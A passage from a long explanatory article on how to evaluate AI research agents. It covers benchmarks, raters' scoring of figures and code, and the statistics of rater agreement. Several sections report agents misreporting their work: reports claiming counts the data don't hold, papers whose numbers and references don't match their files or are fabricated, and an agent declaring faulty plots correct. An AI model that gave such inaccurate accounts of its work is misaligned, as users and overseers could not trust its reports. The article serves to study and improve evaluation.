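| CopilotJ, counting bright spots in cell nuclei | 0.71 | The report claimed 1,609 nuclei, but the table held 266. The reference had 2,062. | Count the rows in the table |
| Codex, same task | 0.87 | It found 1.2 spots per nucleus in one group of cells, where the reference had 36. | Compare the detected spots with the images |
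| DeepSeek Harness, measuring a protein's movement into the nucleus | 0.80 | It said the analysis was still running and stopped. The required table never appeared. | Look for the file |

Finding two of these faults requires no knowledge of biology, and a program could catch both. The fault in the Codex run is much harder to find. Codex used a standard method, ranked the three groups of cells correctly and wrote up its work clearly. But its detection threshold excluded dense clusters of spots, and it never checked that threshold against the images. A specialist could have noticed the missing clusters by overlaying the detections on the original images.

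Raters also need a script to read. Biomni left one in the folder in every run, Claude Code in 60 percent of runs, and CopilotJ, which works through the menus of an image-analysis program, in only 6 percent. Leaving out items that raters can't decide avoids penalizing an agent for a missing script, but it also means raters judge less transparent agents on fewer items.

The ranking also depends on whether agents are scored on process or outcome. When all six agents used the same language model, Agentic-J had the highest process score (0.87) but only the fifth-highest outcome score (0.55). Some of the benchmark's authors helped develop Agentic-J, but they rank agents by outcome alone, which puts it near the bottom.

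Extra time also did not reliably improve the result. When three runs by the same agent on the same task differed in quality, the longest run was the best in only 20 of 70 cases, about what chance would give. In 40 percent of all such sets, the outcome scores differed by more than 0.2, so one run per task can make an agent look much better or worse than it usually is.

### What reviewers of the paper alone missed

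Many users will read an agent's report and never open its code. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined what these readers miss. They had three agents carry out computer-science studies and write them up. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers.

An automatic reviewer from Stanford read only the papers and scored them from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the study's human authors examined each paper alongside its files and recorded specific faults.

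| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few or too narrow experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work doesn't match the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. When reviewers could also open the files, its lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. The mismatches between papers and files included numbers that differed from the results file, settings that differed from the code, and comparisons with methods that the agent had never run. Readers can't detect any of these from the paper alone. But they can sometimes notice a missing experiment, and Codex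 often said that its work was only a pilot study.

The drop in scores is weaker evidence than the faults themselves, because the reviewers changed along with the material. The paper-only reviewer was also poor at judging human work. Its average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. A better reviewer might have caught more from the papers alone. The human inspection is firmer evidence because the authors could compare a number in a paper with the number in a file. However, the two inspectors worked together, so their findings are not two independent ratings.

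The agents differed in ways that matter for scoring. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per attempt, and most often failed to carry out its plan. Codex planned 5.7 and rarely misreported its results, but its studies were often too small. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. These rates describe agents using models from early 2026, but raters can make the same comparisons with any agent. For EarthLink, they would check the report's numbers against the processed data and its description of the methods against the scripts.

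### Where tests can replace raters, and where they can't

The science edition of Terminal-Bench contains only tasks that a program can check. Its first version has 70 tasks, each with its own tests for the files an agent produces, such as a simulation, a proof or a set of measurements. In one task, the agent uses satellite images and a written protocol from experts to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain. The experts make the difficult judgements when they create the task, so nobody has to score each agent's answer by hand.

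Tests need checking as well. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, reviewers confirm that a known solution passes and that an agent trying to cheat fails before they add a task to the benchmark. Grading takes place in a separate environment from the one where the agent works. Of the 920 tasks scientists proposed, only 70 made it into the first version.

Claude Opus 5 had the best result at the launch in August 2026, passing 30.0 percent of its runs. The leaderboard had changed a lot by late October.

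| Model | Runs passed, all 70 tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% |

GPT-6 Astra passed 79 percent of its runs on the eight Earth-science tasks. But only one of the 70 tasks is about the atmosphere and climate, so the leaderboard measures general scientific computing and is weak evidence of how well a model would do the analyses EarthLink performs.

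A pass shows that the output met the tests, but not whether the code follows the plan, whether a colleague could understand it or whether it would work on next year's data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, found that agents working on ordinary software wrote code that passed a project's tests but that the maintainers could not have added to the project as it stood. The code could do its job and still lack adequate tests of its own, break the project's formatting rules or be hard to maintain. A climate script has similar weaknesses if it contains a fixed path to one person's files or an unexplained correction factor.

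Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found similar results when testing six models on work samples from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Those two, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were nearly level on the index, but Fable scored 17 points higher when people graded the work.

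For an evaluation like EarthLink's, tests could confirm that the required files exist, that the units are right and that averages are weighted by cell area. Raters would then have more time to read the scripts, especially to look for choices that the tests don't cover, such as averaging river flow over a month before looking for floods.

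## Scoring the figures

Code that calculates correctly can still produce a misleading figure. A script may weight every grid cell by its area but print the wrong unit on the axis, or leave out the legend that identifies each model's line. A figure score can cover whether the figure shows the right data, whether people can read it correctly, and whether it looks good.

*VisJudge-Bench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides chart quality in a similar way, into fidelity, expressiveness and aesthetics. Fidelity concerns whether a chart distorts its data, as a bar chart can when its axis doesn't start at zero. If two bars stand for 90 and 100 injuries and the axis starts at 80, the second bar is twice as tall as the first, although the count is only 11 percent higher. Expressiveness covers how easily readers can decode a chart and find patterns in it, and aesthetics covers style, layout and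 colour. Each chart gets six scores across these three categories, so an attractive chart with a distorted axis can score high for layout and low for fidelity.

### How EarthLink's scale mixes these qualities

EarthLink's raters gave the figures and text one combined score. The table applies the wording of their scale to some typical faults.

| Fault | What it harms | Score on EarthLink's scale |
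|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent fonts or slightly mismatched colours | Appearance | 4 |
| A missing label that readers can do without | Reading | 4 |
| Unattractive charts with little explanatory text | Appearance | 3 |
| Wrong unit or label on an axis | Reading | 3 |
| Text that clearly contradicts the figure | Text | 2 |
| A neat figure of the wrong years, with matching text | Data | No level describes it |

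A dull but accurate chart and a chart with the wrong unit can both get a 3, so developers can't tell from the score alone whether to fix the styling or the content. The last row shows a more serious gap in the scale. A rater who notices the wrong years can't give a 4, because a 4 requires correct content, but none of the lower levels describes a tidy figure of the wrong data.

The scale relies heavily on agreement between text and figures, but checking for agreement can't reveal this kind of fault in EarthLink's output. A language model writes the text from the finished image, so if a figure shows the wrong years, the text will probably describe the wrong years too.

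### A poor colour range and a missing colour bar

The supplement to *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change* has two before-and-after figures that help to separate polish from scientific error. The first is the set of maps whose colour scale ran from −80 to 80 watts per square metre, although almost all the values were negative. EarthLink's image-checking agent had the scale changed to −80 to 0, the white margins cropped and the title moved.

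Suppose the scale had 16 colours. Before the change, each colour covered 10 watts, so −42 and −48 looked identical. After the change, each covered 5 watts, so the two values looked different. The original maps were accurate but hard to read in detail, so a 4 seems fair.

Any positive values now lie above the new range, and plotting software usually gives them the same colour as the top of the range. If a few regions were well above zero, readers can no longer distinguish them from regions close to zero. A rater should check the largest value in the data before treating the change as an improvement.

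The second figure, the model-performance chart without a colour bar, is a heatmap (a grid of coloured cells) that compares each climate model's error with the median model's. Readers couldn't tell whether red meant a larger or smaller error, so they could have ranked the models backwards. The supplement calls the omission a "significant scientific flaw". The revised figure has a colour bar, green and magenta in place of red and blue, and a title explaining that green is better.

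EarthLink's 2025 scale is unclear about how to score the original heatmap, which has no colour bar. A figure with a missing label can score 4, but only if readers can still understand it. The description of a 3 includes wrong labels, ranges and units, but not a missing colour bar. Raters could reasonably choose 2 or 3, and a lenient one might treat the colour bar as a label and choose 4. A rubric can prevent this disagreement by listing missing legends and colour bars as faults that make a figure unreadable.

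The EarthLink team selected both examples and doesn't report how often the checking agent misses such faults. The 2025 version had a similar agent, and figures still scored lowest.

### An order for checking a figure

Raters should judge appearance last. It is the quickest quality to judge but the least important, and an attractive chart may make them less suspicious of its numbers. The example below, a line chart of monthly rainfall over the Amazon, uses invented values for EarthLink's precipitation task.

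The rater starts by picking one plotted value and finding it in the data. Suppose one model's line is at 5.2 millimetres per day in March. Climate models store precipitation in kilograms per square metre per second. A kilogram of water spread over a square metre is one millimetre deep, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the model's original value should be about 0.00006. If it isn't, the script may have plotted another month, region or model, or converted the units wrongly. Checking a second line can show whether the legend has swapped two models' names.

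The plotted value may match the processed data even when those data are wrong, for instance because the script did not weight the grid cells. The rater should record that error in the code score and judge the figure only on whether it presents the processed data faithfully.

The rater next checks the labels and units. If the axis said millimetres per month, a value of 5.2 would mean the Amazon was as dry as a desert, when the correct monthly figure would be about 160. They also check that the legend names every line, that the plotted range doesn't cut off any data, and that any colour scale has a bar.

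Then the rater compares the figure with the claims in its caption or the accompanying text. If the chart showed an average of 5.2 for the models and 6.0 for the ERA5 reference, the models would be 13 percent too dry, which would support EarthLink's claim of a dry bias of 13 to 16 percent. EarthLink's report also described a clear "generational signal", with newer versions of climate models generally doing better than older ones, but its example was a single pair of models from the same family. To check this claim, a rater would have to find the other pairs among the 21 ranked models and see whether the newer version usually ranked higher.

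Tracing one or two values will usually expose a mistake that affects the whole figure, such as a wrong conversion, but it won't find an isolated bad point. The rater looks at fonts, spacing and colours only after these checks.

### What professional astronomers look for

*AstroVisBench* (Joseph, Husain and colleagues, 2025) tested figures separately from the analysis behind them. Its 432 plotting tasks came from 110 tutorial notebooks for astronomers, which combine code, text and figures. For each task, the model received the correct code for the earlier steps and had to write the code for the figure. A mistake in the analysis therefore couldn't spoil the figure, as it can in EarthLink's runs.

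Five astronomers with doctorates compared the models' figures with the originals. They gave each figure one of three grades and a short explanation. "No error" meant the figure conveyed the same key information, even if its colours or symbols differed. "Minor error" meant a small change to the code, or a clearer request, would fix the figure. "Major error" meant the figure conveyed very different information.

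This scale partly sorts faults by how easy they are to repair, which suits a scientist who will edit the code better than a reader of the finished report. For example, a missing colour bar would probably be a minor error under the astronomers' definitions because one line of code can add it, but the reader can't interpret the chart without it.

The astronomers found that the models often did not follow the conventions of the field, such as the order of values on a magnitude axis. Magnitude measures brightness, with smaller numbers for brighter objects, so astronomers often invert the axis. A rater from another field could easily miss this kind of mistake. The models also cut off parts of the data, chose unsuitable axis scales, failed to bring out faint objects in images and used fonts too small to read.

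All five astronomers scored the figures for 30 of the tasks. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.53 on the error grade and 0.44 on which of two figures they preferred when both had the same grade. Preferences between equally correct figures depend more on taste, which is a good reason to keep appearance out of the correctness score.

Joseph and colleagues then compared model judges with the astronomers on those tasks. The judge they chose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was about as good as one more astronomer at ranking the figures. Its grades had a correlation of 0.82 with the astronomers' average grades. A sixth astronomer who agreed with each of the five as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.80 with that average. The correlation between pairs of astronomers was lower, at 0.69, because one person's grades are less steady than an average of five people's.

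The result makes the judge look slightly better than it is, because the team chose it as the best of five models on the same 30 tasks. A correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient. By this judge's grades, the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drew an error-free figure in only 16 percent of attempts. About 58 percent of its attempts either failed to produce a proper figure or produced one with major errors. Much stronger models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro.

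### Disputed ratings and charts without data

VisJudge-Bench has 3,090 charts and dashboards collected from the web, too many for a small expert panel to score from scratch. Xie and colleagues recruited 603 crowd workers and assigned three to score each image. Software flagged images with widely differing scores and proposed corrections, such as removing an outlying score. Three experts in visual analysis then reviewed all the images, flagged or not, and accepted, changed or rejected the proposed corrections. They discussed difficult cases until they agreed.

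A smaller evaluation could send only its disputed outputs to another expert, but removing outlying scores is risky when a fault is hard to see. If a figure gets scores of 5, 5 and 2, the 2 may come from the only rater who traced a value and found that its unit was wrong. The extra expert needs to know why each rater chose their score, and should check the alleged fault against the data before deciding which score to discount.

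Model judges did much worse on these images than on the astronomy figures. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43 overall and 0.26 for fidelity. On dashboards, which combine several charts, its correlation for fidelity was about zero. Most of the judges were also too generous. The human scores averaged 3.13 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for GPT-5 and 3.87 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People gave one chaotic chart 1.67, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 3.08 and praised its "excellent spatial organization".

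In the two studies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.82 on the astronomy figures and 0.40 on the web images. For the astronomy figures, the model was given a correct figure for comparison and the code for both. For the web images it had only the picture, and several of the scores were about taste. The lack of a reference figure probably caused much of the difference, though the charts and human raters also differed. Most of EarthLink's tasks have no reference figure, so the web image result is probably the better guide to how well a model would judge them.

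The web images in VisJudge-Bench also came without their source data, so its fidelity score covers only visible distortion. A clean chart of false numbers could get full marks for fidelity. Raters of an agent's work have the data files and can check its figures against them. Organisers should give those files to any model judge as well.

### Are figures still the weakest part?

EarthLink, which scored lower on figures than on plans and code, ran on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. *Toward AI VIS Co-Scientists* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from an agent built on GPT-5.4. The agent's task, from a 2025 scientific visualization contest, was to help users find promising recycled aluminium alloys among 324,632 candidates. In about two hours, it studied the data, planned a design and built an interactive dashboard of linked charts. Five visualization researchers scored the work from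 1 to 5, and the table gives some of their scores.

| What the raters judged | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The data report makes correct assumptions | 4.6 | 4–5 |
| The linked charts help users make sense of the data | 4.6 | 4–5 |
| The dashboard lets users complete the contest tasks | 4.2 | 3–5 |
| The design plan follows established principles | 4.0 | 3–5 |
| The charts suit the data and their purpose | 3.8 | 2–5 |

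The raters complained of missing legends, unclear colour meanings and crowded panels. The agent's own evaluator had passed the dashboard on every criterion, although it also flagged one panel as dense.

The low score for the charts is weak evidence of a general pattern. The five raters scored a single dashboard, and all of them belonged to the paper's author team, so they weren't independent. The charts scored 0.2 points below the design plan, a gap that one rater could have closed by scoring the charts one point higher. The raters didn't score code quality separately.

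Miao and colleagues used one test that other evaluations could adopt. They took statements from the reports of the contest's winners and had the raters judge how well the agent's work supported them. A statement about the trade-off between an alloy's strength and its thermal and electrical performance got a unanimous 5, but one about how an ingredient alloy affects the copper, titanium and zinc content got only 2.4. For EarthLink's El Niño task, raters could similarly check whether the figures show a difference that experts already know exists between models.

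*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a July 2026 field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, gives a more direct account of agents overlooking bad figures. It includes James Ferguson's experience of building a plotting library called kuva. Ferguson wrote the first 11 plot types by hand, then used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to expand the library to more than 60. The agent would declare a plot correct when it had overlapping labels, a wrong axis or an upside-down element. Automatic tests checked the numbers and structure, but Ferguson concluded that someone had to look at every plot. The test suite now produces more than 900 plots.

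This is one developer's account, and it gives no count of faulty plots. The agent was also checking its own work, using models that are no longer the best available. EarthLink's checking agent did notice a missing colour bar, so agents can catch some faults, but neither source gives the share they catch.

Figures were thus still a clear weakness in agents from the first half of 2026. These studies don't establish that figures were the weakest part, because none had experts score a current agent's plan, code and figures side by side. Code may well contain more serious errors, since silent errors in code are harder to spot than a missing legend.

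## Measuring how far the raters agree

EarthLink's evaluation did not include an agreement statistic. Several exist, and they can produce very different values for the same scores because raters can differ in more than one way.

### How raters differ

A strict rater gives lower scores than the others throughout, so fewer outputs pass, but may still rank the outputs in the same order. Other raters rank them differently, perhaps because one cares most about the physics and another about whether a colleague could rerun the script. Some avoid the ends of the scale and give nearly everything a 3 or a 4, which makes good and bad work look alike.

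A rater may also let their view of one dimension influence their score on another, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, a good-looking figure can make the code behind it seem better. Agreement statistics can't reveal this effect. If the same figure impresses all the raters, their code scores rise together and agreement may even improve, although the scores now measure the code's quality less accurately.

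### Three raters and six outputs

In this invented example, Rater A is generous, Rater B always gives one point less than Rater A, and Rater C gives only 3s and 4s.

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| **Average** | **3.83** | **2.83** | **3.33** | **3.33** |

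Raw agreement is the share of comparisons in which two raters gave the same score. Three raters make three pairs, so six outputs give 18 comparisons. The scores match in four comparisons (22 percent) and differ by at most one point in 16 (89 percent). Publishing only the second percentage makes the raters seem to agree far more than publishing only the first.

Kappa corrects for matches that happen by luck. For two raters, the formula is:

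kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Pairing each of Rater A's six scores with each of Rater B's six gives 36 pairs. Seven of them match, so the chance agreement is 19 percent. The two raters never give the same output the same score, so kappa is (0 − 0.19) ÷ (1 − 0.19), or −0.24. By this measure they agree less than they would by chance, even though they rank the outputs identically.

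Plain kappa treats a gap of one point like a gap of four. Weighted kappa counts small gaps as smaller disagreements:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement)

With quadratic weights, disagreement is the average squared gap between two scores. For A and B the observed value is 1, and the chance value, averaged over all 36 pairings, is 3.28, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1 ÷ 3.28, or 0.69. With linear weights, which use the unsquared gap, the chance value is 1.44 and weighted kappa drops to 0.31. A published weighted kappa therefore means little to readers who don't know which weights were used.

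The intraclass correlation, or ICC, handles any number of raters at once. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs:

ICC = output variance ÷ (output variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Rater variance measures how much the raters differ in strictness. Leftover variance covers everything else, such as a rater who likes one output unusually well. To estimate all three, let *n* be the number of outputs (6) and *k* the number of raters (3). The calculation starts with three mean squares, which measure how far groups of scores spread:

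- The output mean square is *k* times the sum of (output average − overall average)², divided by *n* − 1. It comes to 2.27.
- The rater mean square is *n* times the sum of (rater average − overall average)², divided by *k* − 1. It comes to 1.50.
- The leftover mean square is the sum of (score − output average − rater average + overall average)² over all 18 scores, divided by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1). It comes to 0.37.

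Noise also adds to the spread of the averages, so the next step subtracts it. The output variance is (2.27 − 0.37) ÷ 3, or 0.63, and the rater variance is (1.50 − 0.37) ÷ 6, or 0.19. The leftover variance is 0.37. The ICC is the output variance divided by the sum of all three, 0.63 ÷ 1.19, or 0.53, so just over half of the variation in a single rater's scores reflects differences between the outputs. With only six outputs, this estimate would be very uncertain in practice.

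Another version of the ICC leaves the rater variance out of the sum, so differences in strictness between raters don't affect it. It gives 0.63 here. That version suits a ranking, but an evaluation with a pass mark needs the absolute-agreement version, because a harsh rater changes who passes. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), for example, raters scored simulated hearing consultations by people and by an AI system. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from about 0.57 to 0.92 on the separate dimensions, but the absolute-agreement ICC for the overall score was only 0.57, because the raters ranked the consultations more alike than they scored them.

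### From one rater to a panel

An ICC of 0.53 describes one rater working alone. Most evaluations use an average, which is steadier. If *r* is the single-rater ICC, then 1 − *r* is the share of variation due to raters and noise, and averaging over *k* raters divides that share by *k*. The reliability of the average, *r_k*, is therefore *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*), which simplifies to:

r_k = k r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r)

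For the three raters above, this is 3 × 0.53 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.53), or 0.77. The formula also runs backwards, from a published panel value to a single rater:

r = r_k ÷ (k − (k − 1) r_k)

Authors tend to quote the averaged value, which can be high even when individual raters are unreliable. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports an averaged ICC of 0.79 for the empathy of simulated counsellors. That value is for 15 raters, and the value for a single rater is 0.20. But only eight to ten of the raters scored each conversation, and for that many the formula gives 0.67 to 0.71.

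Published panels vary widely. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four school-counselling experts each rated the same 24 sessions for overall helpfulness. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to diabetes patients without knowing whether a chatbot or a clinician had written them.

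| What the panel rated | Raters averaged | ICC, one rater | ICC, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing consultations | 2 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| School counselling sessions | 4 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Answers to diabetes patients | 3 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Empathy of simulated counsellors | 15 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The empathy ratings look better than the hearing ratings in the last column but are far worse in the single-rater column, so comparisons between studies have to use the single-rater values. Verbal labels don't help much, because authors use different cutoffs and don't always say whether a label applies to one rater or to a panel.

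The same arithmetic can make a model judge look better than it is. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) computed the ICC for four human graders of physics exams, then added GPT-4o as a fifth grader and computed it again. This is a sensible way to check whether a judge agrees with human graders. But four raters with a single-rater ICC of 0.50 have an averaged ICC of 0.80, and a fifth rater who is no better raises it to 0.83, so a rise in the averaged value doesn't show that the judge is better than the people. The single-rater value is more useful for that comparison.

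Noise in the experts' scores also limits how well anyone else can appear to match them. In the German counselling data, the four experts' average score had a correlation of only 0.57 with a separate set of ratings, one per session, by the same pool of experts. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.82 and 0.53) corrects for the noise and gives about 0.86. A model judge with a correlation of 0.57 might therefore be close to the best that such ratings allow. The correction assumes that the errors in the two sets are unrelated, which is doubtful when a judge and the experts both overrate tidy prose.

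### ProCARE: a panel of five on 36 clinical tasks

*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for studies that use routine health records instead of a clinical trial. Its evaluation, with 36 tasks and expert scores from 1 to 5, is the closest match to EarthLink's, and the paper does report agreement statistics.

The data came from 1,295 liver-cancer patients at one hospital, with 12,847 visits spread over 54 linked tables. Fan and colleagues wrote 12 research questions, such as how long patients stay free of recurrence after surgery. They gave the agent each question at three levels of detail: the goal alone, the goal with an approach, and the goal with an exact method.

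ProCARE first records what each table contains and which dates and variables it can support. It then writes a structured study design, generates code, and checks the code against the design. The report may include a claim only if the agent can link it to a result. With Gemini 3 Pro as its language model, ProCARE produced working code on 92 percent of tasks, compared with 89 percent for Codex and 86 percent for Claude Code. Six percent of the factual claims in its reports lacked support, compared with 14 and 16 percent for the other two.

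Those comparisons use automatic checks and model judges. To test the automatic scores, Fan and colleagues recruited three clinicians who specialise in liver disease and two statisticians. All five scored the design, the figures and the report for every task, but only the statisticians scored the code, giving 612 scores in total. The last two columns below come from applying the panel formula to the published values.

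| Dimension | Raters | Average score | Published agreement | One rater | Three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 5 | 4.38 | ICC 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Figures | 5 | 4.50 | ICC 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Report | 5 | 4.13 | ICC 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Code | 2 | 4.42 | Weighted kappa 0.76 | about 0.76 | about 0.90 |

The reliability of 0.79 for the figures applies to the average of five raters' scores. A single rater would reach about 0.43, so more than half of the variation in that rater's scores would not come from differences between the figures. Three raters, the number given in EarthLink's methods section, would reach about 0.69. Reaching 0.90 would take twelve raters. The published 95 percent interval for the panel, 0.66 to 0.88, corresponds to 0.28 to 0.59 for one rater.

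This is less alarming when converted to points. The tasks' average figure scores had a standard deviation of 0.53. Multiplying by the square root of 1 − 0.79 gives a typical error of about 0.24 points for an average of five raters. With the same noise, the error for three raters is about 0.31. An output that scores 3.2 is very probably worse than one that scores 4.6, but the difference between 4.3 and 4.5 could easily be noise.

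The 0.76 for code is a quadratically weighted kappa for two raters, which is close to a single-rater ICC, so it should be compared with the 0.43 for figures, not the 0.79. On that comparison, the two statisticians agreed on code far better than the full panel agreed on anything else. This is plausible, since they had the same training and were judging something they could run.

But the published code scores don't fit that explanation. The paper reports a median of 4.42 over 36 tasks, but two whole-number scores average to a multiple of 0.5, so the median must be a multiple of 0.25. The standard deviation of 0.21 is also too small. If two raters mostly agree and their scores average 4.42, most tasks must get a 4 from both or a 5 from both, which gives a standard deviation near 0.5. A value of 0.21 suggests that one rater gave a 4 and the other a 5 on most tasks, in which case kappa would be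 near zero.

The five-person panels have a similar problem. Averages of five whole numbers are multiples of 0.2, so they can't give the published medians of 4.33, 4.67 and 4.17, although averages of three could. If the 0.79 for figures describes three ratings per task, one rater's reliability is 0.56 rather than 0.43. Alternatively, the raters may have averaged finer sub-scores first, which the scoring form allowed. Only the raw scores could show which explanation is right.

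The study's design probably helps the raters agree. Each question appears three times with increasing detail, and more detailed requests generally led to better work on the automatic measures, so the panel had some easy differences to agree on. The 36 tasks also cover only 12 separate questions, so the interval of 0.66 to 0.88 looks more precise than it is. Giving code to a separate panel did not prevent a halo effect, because the two statisticians also scored the figures and reports for the same tasks.

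ProCARE's experts scored figures highest of the four dimensions, whereas EarthLink's raters scored them lowest. In ProCARE, figures scored only 0.12 points above design, which is well within the error, so the result isn't evidence that figures are now the strongest part of an agent's work. Figures also had the lowest automatic scores for the same outputs. The automatic and expert figure scores still had a correlation of 0.75, because correlation doesn't depend on whether the two sets of scores have the same average.

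### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Critical items in BIABench, the bioimage benchmark, show how far kappa and raw agreement can drift apart. Pan and colleagues compared their model judge with a cell biologist on 221 of these yes/no items. The biologist failed eight, and the judge caught four of the eight. Raw agreement was 97 percent and kappa was 0.52. About three false alarms by the judge reproduce both numbers:

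| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert passed** | 210 | 3 | 213 |
| **Expert failed** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | 214 | 7 | 221 |

The two raters agree on 214 of 221 items, or 96.8 percent. But one passes 213 items and the other 214, so they would agree on most items by chance. Chance agreement is (213 × 214 + 8 × 7) ÷ 221², or 93.4 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.968 − 0.934) ÷ (1 − 0.934), or 0.52.

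A judge that passed every item without looking would agree with the expert 96.4 percent of the time but have a kappa of 0. The low kappa here reflects a real problem, since the judge missed half of the serious faults. It is also imprecise, because it is based on only eight failures, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.16 to 0.77. On items of medium importance, where failures were more common, raw agreement was lower (89 percent) but kappa was higher (0.71), and the judge missed only 28 percent of the faults. Readers can learn more from a small table of counts like the one above than from either statistic alone.

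Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. In the co-scientist study, Goel and colleagues found that pairs of model judges agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether a plan raised ethical problems, yet kappa was below 0.25. It was low because almost none of the plans raised any.

The ICC and related measures have the same weakness when outputs are too similar. The German counselling paper also includes a set of six sessions, on which pairs of experts gave the same score 42 percent of the time and came within one point 94 percent of the time. The figures for the 24 school-counselling sessions were almost the same, at 47 and 97 percent. But Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, was 0.24 for the six sessions and 0.52 for the 24. The paper attributes the lower value to the narrow range of quality in the smaller set.

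The ICC can even fall below zero. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to plan a genetic analysis of who responds to immunotherapy for lung cancer. Some runs had access to a library of ready-made research procedures. Two experts scored the 21 outputs without knowing which runs had the library. Those runs averaged 5.50 out of 7, and the others averaged 5.11. The single-rater ICC was −0.15.

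A true share can't be negative, but the estimate can be, because it subtracts noise from the spread of the output averages, as in the step (2.27 − 0.37) ÷ 3 above. It falls below zero when the averages differ less than noise alone would make them. The experts' scores for the same output were close in absolute terms, differing by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. But that is more than the 0.39 points Yao and colleagues were trying to measure, and they rightly treat the library's advantage as unconfirmed.

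A narrow range of quality may also explain why the clinicians in the diabetes study agreed least on clinical accuracy, even though it sounds more objective than empathy. The single-rater ICC was 0.09 for accuracy and 0.32 for empathy. If nearly all the answers were accurate, there were few differences in accuracy for the clinicians to agree on. Including outputs with planted faults would widen the range and can also test the raters.

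### What to do about disagreement

When raters disagree, the simplest remedy is for them to discuss their scores and then rescore. This works well when one rater has spotted a fault that the others missed and can easily point out, such as a wrong unit, but badly when the others just give way to a senior colleague. The agreement statistic should still be calculated from the original scores.

Organisers can also send an output to a third rater when the first two disagree, commonly when their scores differ by two points or more. In the invented example, Raters A and B are always one point apart, so this rule would never apply, even though A gives outputs 3 and 4 the pass mark of 4 and B gives them a 3. A better rule also calls in the third rater whenever one score is a pass and the other is a fail. Rater C would then score both outputs, giving output 3 a 4 and output 4 a 3.

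When one rater is consistently strict, a statistical model can correct for it:

score = overall average + quality of the output + leniency of the rater + leftover

In the example, A's leniency is +0.5, B's is −0.5 and C's is 0. The correction changes the averages only when some raters don't score every output. Suppose only B and C score output 2 and only A and C score output 4. Both outputs average 3.5. After the correction, output 2 rises to 3.75 and output 4 falls to 3.25, which restores the order that the full panel gave them.

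This model assumes that a strict rater is equally strict everywhere on the scale, which doesn't hold for someone like Rater C. Exam boards often use a fuller version, the many-facet Rasch model, which can also estimate how each rater uses the steps of the scale. Models of this kind can't detect whether the panel as a whole is too lenient, because they adjust each rater towards the group.

Finally, organisers can report the disagreement without trying to resolve it. In the example, Rater A would pass four of the six outputs, while Raters B and C would pass two each, though not the same two. Readers learn more from these counts than from being told only that two outputs averaged at least 4.

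Reporting only the cases where all the raters agreed can make a preference look stronger than it is. In the co-scientist study, experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of comparisons, and on the goals where all three experts agreed, they preferred it 31 to 2. If each expert had simply had a 70 percent chance of picking the trained model's plan, regardless of the goal, unanimous votes on 100 goals would have split about 34 to 3. The 31 to 2 count therefore adds almost nothing to the 70 percent figure, and it isn't evidence that the experts agreed about particular plans.

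### When the disagreement is about the science

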